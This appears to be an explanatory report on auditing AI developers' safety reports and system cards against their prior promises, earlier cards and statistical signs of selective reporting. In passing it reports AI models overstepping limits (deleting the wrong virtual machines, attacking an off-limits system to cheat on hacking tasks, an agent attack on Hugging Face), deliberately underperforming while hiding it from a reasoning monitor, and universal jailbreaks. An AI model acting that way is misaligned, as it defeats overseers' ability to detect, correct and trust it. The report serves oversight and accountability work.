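All of these audits depended on a dated record of what the researchers had planned. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until leading journals announced that, from 2005, they would consider only trials registered in advance. Registrations then rose by 73% in five months. A plan's date is useful only if it precedes the results, but researchers still register many trials late. Each trial's plan should also have a single authoritative version. COMPare found one trial with three different sets of outcomes, all from about the same time, in two registries and a protocol.

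The outcome has to be precise enough to check. The 2024 audit of gastroenterology and liver trials excluded 27 of 312 trials because their primary outcomes were too vague. An outcome such as "improvement in symptoms" would let researchers choose the symptom scale and the measurement date afterwards.

A registry can show that a trial exists without revealing its results. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) traced 544 registered trials and found reports of any kind from only 382. Some of the other 162 may have been late. To learn whether missing results are unfavorable, outsiders need access to full results held by someone other than the researchers, as the FDA held them for antidepressants. For the eight oldest drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

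## Checking safety reports against what developers promised to test

Outsiders can check an AI developer's system card by comparing it with what the developer said in advance, much as COMPare checked medical papers. The hard part is finding the plan, because no public registry holds AI developers' test plans. An auditor has to piece one together from other dated statements.

### What can stand in for a protocol

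The best substitute is usually the developer's safety framework. It has a date, applies to each powerful model the company releases, and names the dangers the company will test for, but it may not name the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives no details of its capability evaluations. This is like a clinical trial protocol that commits researchers to measuring depression without specifying which scale they will use or when.

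Public pledges, such as the commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023, are broader and often vaguer still. An announcement that an evaluation is planned or under way covers less but can be easier to check. In August 2026, OpenAI said that government agencies and some AI safety organizations would test Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised that the system card would say more about its safety, security and alignment tests. An auditor can look for each of these in the card.

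OpenAI had already kept one such promise that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, a spokesperson said the company would publish a technical report once its review was complete (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The report came out in August.

If a company has announced that a test is under way, its later silence about the result is also more informative.

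### How the audit works

1. Save a dated copy of every promise before the system card appears.
2. Split the promises into items that the company could keep or break separately.
3. Look for each item in the system card and its appendices, and note which version of the model the company tested.
4. Classify each item as met, changed with notice, changed silently or absent.
5. Ask the company about every item that is not clearly met, and publish its answer.

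Saved copies matter because a company can edit a web page without telling anyone. ConductAtlas (2026), an online tracker, stores dated versions of such pages, each with a hash (a string of characters that changes if the text does). In August 2026 it flagged an edit to the page for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company manages risk, but OpenAI had only replaced a featured article. Because the hash changes after harmless edits as well as serious ones, someone still has to read both versions before accusing a company of quietly weakening a commitment.

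Some promises contain nothing to check. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group. A company can't break a promise that it may do something, so an auditor should list these statements as uncheckable, not as met.

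A company can disclose changes to its tests with little effort. OpenAI (2026) keeps a list of dated changes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. On September 22 it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the appendix. Without that note, anyone who had saved the original card would have found an unannounced change.

Outsiders can learn more about a company's testing by asking the company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The Midas Project, the watchdog group whose findings Gallagher presents, asked whether Google had published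 any. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Outsiders learned from that reply that Google had run the tests but apparently had not published them. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, Google may have published the evaluations only a week late.

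### One audit from start to finish

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, ten months after publishing the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model can reach a "High" or "Critical" level, and each level triggers specific safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

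The table compares the main promises with the card. "Misalignment" here means the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, rather than a person misusing it.

| What OpenAI promised | What the system card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To publish capability tests in all three areas | Four tests in biology, three in cybersecurity and two in self-improvement | Met |
| To explain the decision to release | An account of the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risks | Met |
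| To work with outside evaluators where warranted and feasible | Findings from two outside companies and from US and British government testers | Met |
| To describe the safeguards for a High model | A public summary of a longer internal report | Met, in summary |
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A general description, with no comparison to the standard | Unclear |
| Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard | A detailed description, including failures | Met, in OpenAI's judgment |
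| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI itself calls inadequate for this purpose, and a note on what the promise meant | Disputed |

The card does well on most items, and it includes some embarrassing results. Testers found six complete universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably got past the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden requests. They also found 132 cases in which an automated monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop its own universal jailbreak. An auditor who suspects OpenAI of hiding bad news should count these disclosures as evidence against that.

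Vague wording is the main obstacle to checking the misuse row. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group assesses what is sufficient before the company's leadership decides. OpenAI concluded that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. Since the framework sets no limit on jailbreaks, an auditor can record that conclusion but has no standard for checking it.

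The security row is even harder to check. In the card, OpenAI describes its controls in a few general sentences. One refers to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, perhaps because the company reused the text.

An outsider can't easily check the cybersecurity rating either. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests, but the text of the card doesn't give those thresholds. For one of the biology tests, it does give a threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

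### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The last row of the table led to the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53. The dispute is about two columns in the *Preparedness Framework*. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. In the neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine the company's control of all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

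Days after the release, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had triggered the requirement and not met it. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI had already addressed the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had recently realized its wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

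OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the only reason the table gives for these safeguards is a danger that depends on autonomy. The AI Lab Watch analysis, written ten months before the dispute, interpreted the requirement as the Midas Project later did, but qualified its interpretation with "probably".

Other parts of the framework favor the critics. It lists arguments that OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomy. That suggests that providing evidence of a lack of autonomy was meant to be one way to satisfy the requirement, rather than a reason to skip it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

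Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it published little evidence that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for autonomy and had relied on proxies. It named one proxy, TerminalBench, but gave no score. The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

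The missing proxy results matter more to anyone looking for withheld findings than the missing safeguards do. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring fell short of what a formal report on internal deployment would need, so if it broke a promise, it didn't hide that. But OpenAI said it had relied on the proxy scores and the experts' reasoning, and it left both out of the card, though they may well have been favorable.

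COMPare would probably have accepted the note in the card as disclosure. But OpenAI published the note together with the results, so readers can't tell whether the company would have interpreted its framework the same way for a model with different results.

The dispute has had no clear resolution. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan returned to the subject in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, she reported no ruling. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued then that the models behind the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack makes OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex much harder to use for these later models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier one.

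### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Auditing a single card takes close reading, but a cruder method can cover a whole industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments, most of which signed in 2023. The commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

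The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They gave a company one point for an indicator if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and collected nothing published after 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

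OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average across all 16 to 21%.

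A company could score zero for work it did but didn't disclose, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. For example, it could protect its model weights very well and have a good security reason for disclosing nothing about how. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the scores therefore can't distinguish between what companies didn't do and what they didn't disclose.

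High scores can mislead too. The average for labeling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers also refined their criteria as they scored, which gave them some of the freedom that worries auditors of medical trials. But they published a reason and a source for every score, so the companies can challenge the scores.

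The indicators on public reporting are the most useful for finding withheld results, because they cover information the companies had promised to publish. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also promotes the models. OpenAI ranked first overall but did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations.

### When the promise changes before the result

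A company can weaken its framework before releasing a model and then keep every promise in the new version. An audit against that version would find nothing wrong, which is one reason to save the old ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher notes that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. His account is still awkward for auditors, because a strict promise that is easy to check also gives the company a reason to shade its results, and loosening the promise to remove that temptation leaves little to check.

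Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached. An auditor must first decide which document to check the safety report against, much as COMPare had to choose among the three sets of outcomes for the same trial.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

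A company can also keep the text and still control when it applies. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

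Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating, using the same definition of Critical as in 2025, and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it had paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed certain larger runs for longer. An auditor can't tell whether this was the promised halt, because the duty to halt begins when a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI decides when that has happened, and it already considered the safeguards sufficient when it announced its decision.

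The Critical threshold is open to interpretation. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached Critical. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" requirement.

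A numerical threshold is much easier to check. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders needed no leak or inside knowledge to see that the score was over the limit.

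### Registering evaluations in advance

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies' commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show they had reached it. They also want companies to report publicly on what they did, for example six months later. Following these recommendations for a single model would be similar to registering a clinical trial. Before the final tests, a developer would publish a dated entry naming each test, its settings, the score that would cause concern and the date by which the developer would release the results.

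OpenAI says in its framework that its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI could publish these thresholds before testing each model. If the details of a test were hazardous, or if publishing them would let models learn the answers, a developer could post only a hash of its plan. It could later show the plan to an outside evaluator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

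Registering the model would be harder because developers keep training and adjusting it while they test it, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Irregular tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The people who spent more than 3,500 hours attacking its safeguards used earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also changed the tests. It added four scenarios to its simulated network attacks, repaired another, and ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public benchmark because of technical problems. OpenAI disclosed all of this, and none of it looks sinister. But a registry that allowed such changes would also let a developer test several versions and report only the most reassuring results, unless the developer had to publish the results for every version.

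Registration would also reveal only that a result was due, not what the result was. No regulator routinely receives an AI model's full test results the way the FDA receives a drug's. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it has to ask for them.

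## Comparing safety reports across model versions and companies

An auditor can compare a system card with the developer's previous one. If the developer published a test result for its last model, readers can reasonably expect the same test for the next model or an explanation for its absence. Auditors can also compare cards from different developers, because if one developer can run and publish a test, its rivals probably can too.

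Comparing safety reports across model versions and companies can reveal omissions even when a company never promised a particular test. But developers frequently change their tests, often for good reasons, so many of the differences an auditor finds will have nothing to do with hiding bad results.

### Lining up two cards from one company

1. Save both cards and note the dates of any later edits.
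2. List every test in the older card, including those run by outside evaluators.
3. Look for each test in the newer card by what it measures, since the name may have changed.
4. Compare the settings: the version of the model, how long it could reason, which safeguards were on, the number of questions and the scoring rule.
5. Mark each test as kept, altered, dropped with a reason or dropped without one.
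6. Check each stated reason against the scores in the older card.
7. List the new tests and see how the older model did on them.

Comparing test settings takes the most care. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a safety score from the lowest setting is not comparable with one from the highest.

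OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, is the natural one to compare with Astra. The September card lists scores for Sol beside many of Astra's, and some of Sol's scores differ from those in the July card.

| Test | Sol, July card | Sol, September card | Astra, September card |
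|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 60.5 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 68.4% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Reproducing biological AI models from published papers | 85% | 69% | 83% |
| Following instructions about how to write its own reasoning | 1.3% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

On the same six tasks, Astra was much better than Sol at reproducing biological models. A reader who used Sol's 85% from the July card would instead conclude that Astra was slightly worse. That figure came from a version of Sol with its refusals removed, and possibly from a different set of tasks.

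The last row is even more misleading. It measures how well a model can control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's July figure was for reasoning about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, while its September figures were for 750 to 1,250 tokens, and shorter reasoning is easier to control. The score appears to rise 47-fold from one card to the next, but the like-for-like increase is about fourfold.

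### What changed between July and September

The table applies the four marks to some of the tests in the July card.

| Test in the July card | September card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Same four versions, same adjustment for length | Kept |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions instead of 350, without comment | Altered |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | New scoring rule, which OpenAI disclosed | Altered |
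| Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench (hacking) | Retired as saturated | Dropped with a reason |
| VulnLMP (finding and exploiting flaws in real software) | Retired in favor of other tests and expert assessments | Dropped with a reason |
| Two tests of biological design | Reported one last time, then retired | Dropped with a reason |
| Two prompt injection tests | Retired as saturated | Dropped with a reason |
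| UK AI Security Institute's tests of how well monitors catch a model misbehaving during tasks | Not completed | Dropped with a reason |
| SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | No score in the summary of SecureBio's findings | Dropped without one |
| Forecast of rule-breaking in ChatGPT conversations | None in the sections on model safety and alignment | Possibly dropped without one |

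The forecast is the item most worth pursuing. In July, OpenAI had Sol write new replies to real ChatGPT conversations and estimated how often they would break its content rules. OpenAI predicted that violations involving sexual content would be 40% more common than with GPT-5.5, the previous model, though both rates were very low (0.07% and 0.05%). It also said it could not yet fairly check its earlier forecasts against actual results, and would prioritize doing so for future cards. An auditor should search the rest of the September card, including the appendices, and then ask OpenAI before accusing it of dropping the forecast.

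The missing biology score is easier to explain innocently. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, may not have run the test again. OpenAI also had little to gain by hiding a high score. It already treats Astra as dangerous enough in biology to need its High safeguards, and the same summary includes a record score on another virology test. SecureBio could settle the question without OpenAI's help.

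Small unannounced changes to a test matter when scores are close. Sol scored 55.5% on the virology test in July, and Astra scored 55.78% in September. If OpenAI removed 28 of the 350 questions, Sol's score on the remaining 322 could be between about 52% and 60%, depending on which questions were removed. The published scores therefore can't show which model is better. OpenAI may only have corrected the question count. Either way, Astra's rating is unaffected, because both scores are far above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

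### Retired, renamed and skipped tests

Developers often retire a test because it is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish better models from worse ones. Readers can usually check this in the older card. Sol solved 96.7% of the Capture the Flag challenges in July, which fits OpenAI's explanation for retiring them.

The explanation fits one of the prompt injection tests less well. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or other material to hijack a model that reads it. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on Connectors but only 0.910 on Search and Function-Calling, and OpenAI gave no score for Astra on either test. Astra may have closed the gap, but readers have to trust OpenAI on that.

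OpenAI did publish replacements. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for Sol. In tests with Gray Swan, an outside company, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attacks using the GPT-Red approach, so Gray Swan's less favorable figure is probably the better guide.

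A developer may also retire a test because it turns out to be flawed, and OpenAI's card for Astra shows how to do this well. In a test of protein design, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some trial versions of the model worked out that only one was, because a label in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI explained the flaw and published the scores one last time, with Astra at 0.0% and Sol at 7.6%.

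OpenAI also retired a DNA design test that relied on another program's predictions rather than laboratory results, and introduced three new biology tests. Astra stayed below the danger threshold on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not change its rating. OpenAI set the new thresholds itself, after consulting 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. If it had not reported the old tests a final time, the rating would have rested mostly on thresholds that were new to this card.

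OpenAI left out VulnLMP, but a worse score on it could hardly have changed the conclusion, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity anyway. Otherwise, this would be the most suspicious omission in the table, since dropping the test behind an important rating could hide a bad result. In July, OpenAI had relied on VulnLMP to argue that Sol fell short of the Critical level. Sol found promising flaws in well-defended software but did not turn any of them into a complete attack.

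A developer may still be getting results from a test it has retired. In July, OpenAI replaced Monorepo-Bench, a software engineering test, as a measure of whether models can improve AI systems, because the test was becoming saturated. Two months later, OpenAI used the same test to study whether Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught.

Renamed tests can also cause false alarms. In the July card, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" and said that the test had not changed. In September, it replaced the term "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming". Someone who searched only for the old names would wrongly record two missing tests. Merged categories, such as "hate" and "harassment", which OpenAI combined in July, need more care because a combined score can stay flat while one category gets worse and the other improves.

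Smaller releases often get fewer tests as well. OpenAI used VulnLMP to rule out the Critical level for Sol, then applied the conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna because they were weaker on other hacking tests. This inference is reasonable if the easier tests predict results on the harder one. On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, and described them in an appendix to Astra's card. An auditor who expected a separate card for each product would count the dots card as missing.

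### Bad news that the company did report

OpenAI reported several ways in which its models had got worse, so comparing these two cards only by their missing tests would give a distorted picture. In July, it disclosed that Sol took seriously inappropriate actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it deleted three others instead and may have destroyed unsaved work. Sol was also slightly less safe on the most dangerous biology requests, scoring 0.943 against 0.958 for GPT-5.5.

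The main deterioration in September was that the model became harder to monitor, which OpenAI reported in the card's opening summary. Developers often catch misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, but Astra writes shorter reasoning and leaves out more of the incriminating parts. It also needs written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve math problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

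OpenAI also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this behavior if Astra tried it on its own.

Like the jailbreaks disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, these admissions should make an auditor somewhat less suspicious of the gaps. They also make some of the good results harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks and found 34 serious cases of misaligned behavior by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. But it identified these cases by judging the models' chains of thought. If Astra reveals less there, the monitor may have missed some of its misbehavior, making the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that readers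 should weigh its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring, but the published figures don't separate better behavior from missed cases.

### Comparing companies

Companies use different tests, so an auditor can rarely compare their cards line by line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called the July card "a light read" and said it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. To test that impression, someone would need to check every company's card for models from the same period against the same list of questions.

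Outsiders can check whether a company tested its model both before and after adding safeguards. The earlier tests show what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI, compared what developers had reported.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
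|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions it did not clearly define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Only a statement that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to get past the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests to see whether the models would comply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A report that covered only knowledge would have made the two look equally risky.

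The models in that table are now old, but OpenAI reported biology results of both kinds for a newer one, Astra. On a test of the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Astra had refused many of the questions, however, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, the score would probably fall between the two, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. A company that published only the lower number would mislead readers about what the model can do, even though the number was accurate.

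McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a more detailed checklist for tests of chemical and biological dangers. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. An auditor uses it to check whether a report gives, among other things:

- the number and type of questions, with an example
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
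- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores
- how human experts did on the same questions
- which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability
- how long the company had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what they mean

The STREAM checklist makes changes between versions easier to spot. Readers can see that OpenAI's virology test went from 350 questions to 322 because OpenAI reported the number both times. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies sometimes modify public tests substantially without clearly explaining the changes. They recommend that when details are too dangerous to publish, the company show them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor test.

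### What larger surveys have found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from how they build a model to how people use it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that the 2024 version covered 14 models and assessed the reporting of risk tests only in broad terms. Such an index can identify a secretive company but is less useful for finding a particular missing result.

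Reuel and colleagues studied a narrower subject in more detail. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each on what it reported about seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labor behind data and content moderation. They also interviewed developers.

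Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The comparison may slightly favor the outside researchers, because the systematic search for their papers kept only peer-reviewed work, while developers' reports didn't have to be peer-reviewed. The study also excluded from its counts joint evaluations with groups such as the UK AI Security Institute, since these mostly concern dangers outside its seven subjects. Readers can therefore learn little about dangerous capabilities from its figures.

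Developers said in the interviews that they often gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them, which would explain some of the gaps. That is a poor excuse for publishing nothing about, for example, the working conditions of content moderators, but it doesn't suggest that the companies hid embarrassing results.

### Results that no company reports

If every developer leaves out the same result, comparing their safety reports won't reveal the omission. Outside researchers can sometimes supply the missing result by testing the models themselves, as they have with bias. But testing can't uncover facts that only the developer knows, such as what it paid its content moderators or where all its training data came from.

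A checklist written independently of the cards helps an auditor notice when all the companies have left the same item blank. But it includes only the dangers its writers have thought of. OpenAI built a new test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the test, a model faces very hard hacking problems and can cheat by breaking into a nearby system that is off limits. Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

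Comparing the July card with earlier ones would not have revealed that this result was missing, because OpenAI had not yet created the test. But the July card did contain a hint in Sol's results on ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems OpenAI later used for the new test. OpenAI counted only solutions that used the intended flaw and had an automated judge reject shortcuts, so an auditor could have asked how many solutions the judge had rejected. OpenAI also reported in that card that METR, an outside evaluator, had detected an unusually high rate of cheating by Sol, so it wasn't hiding this tendency.

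The new test also shows why counting negative findings is a bad way to rank companies. By publishing it, OpenAI made an alarming figure about Sol public, while a competitor that never built such a test has no such figure. On a simple count of admitted failures, DeepSeek's R1, for which Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety tests, would look safer than either Sol or Astra. A fairer comparison would start with how many of the same tests each company had reported, then compare results only on the tests they have in common.

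## Statistical signs of selective reporting

The methods described so far compare a safety report with something else, such as a promise, an older report or a regulator's file. Medical researchers have developed tests that need only the published results. If researchers publish only their favorable results, those results may form a pattern that would otherwise be unlikely. But the tests require many comparable numbers, and AI developers rarely publish enough.

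### Patterns in the published results

A funnel plot has one dot for each study of the same question, plotted by effect size and precision. The dots form a funnel because large, precise studies cluster near the true effect, while small studies scatter widely on both sides. If researchers have left disappointing small studies unpublished, one side of the wide end looks empty. But the same gap can appear if small trials show larger effects because they enroll sicker patients, who have more to gain, or because researchers run them less carefully. A normal-looking plot is also only weak evidence against selective reporting, as the antidepressant trials showed.

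A p-curve shows how the statistically significant p-values from a set of studies are distributed. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a treatment does nothing, the significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If it works, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 74% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01 and only about 3% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster just below 0.05 therefore suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. A fairly flat curve is harder to interpret, because studies too small to detect a real effect reliably can also produce one. The p-curve also can't detect studies that researchers dropped for lack of significance, because it leaves out all nonsignificant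 results.

Researchers can also look for bunching with the caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below a threshold. In a narrow band, the two counts should be about equal, so a surplus on the favorable side suggests selection. Finding enough results is difficult. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) used this test, and one of its comparisons had only three estimates in the band.

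AI developers set thresholds, such as the score at which they start to treat a model as dangerous. Many scores just below these thresholds might mean that developers repeated tests until they got a reassuring result. It could also mean that they improved their safeguards until the model passed and then stopped, which is how a safety threshold is supposed to work.

### Too many good results

*An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (Ioannidis and Trikalinos, 2007) proposed comparing the number of statistically significant results in a group of studies with the number expected. For each study, the analyst estimates the chance of a significant result, given the study's size and a plausible true effect, and the sum of these chances is the expected number. Ioannidis and Trikalinos applied the test to eight large groups of clinical trials as illustrations and found a clear or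 possible excess in six. An excess can come from unpublished studies, selective analysis or fabricated data, and the test can't show which.

Suppose a system card reports 20 independent safety tests, all with favorable results. If each test had an 80% chance of a favorable result, all 20 would come out well only about 1% of the time, and a reader would have good reason to suspect that some results were missing. At 90%, this would happen about 12% of the time, and at 95%, about 36%. How suspicious a perfect record is therefore depends on a rate that the reader has to guess.

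The blog Replication Index describes the same weakness in the original test, which may indicate bias where there is none if the analyst underestimates the studies' chances of success. A reader of an AI system card might estimate the expected success rate from the company's earlier cards. But if the company selected those results too, the estimate would be too high and the new card would not appear selectively reported.

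The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If the 20 tests fall into five groups, and the tests within each group always come out the same way, the chance of a perfect record at the 80% rate is 33% rather than 1%. The method also often misses real selection when there are few studies. *Significance-chasing bias*, a conference abstract on the method, therefore recommends applying it across many similar groups of studies.

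### The best of many tries

A developer can also mislead readers with a single number by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Every score reflects some luck, and the highest score probably reflects more good luck than most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, and offers a way to correct leaderboard scores and show how uncertain each model's rank is.

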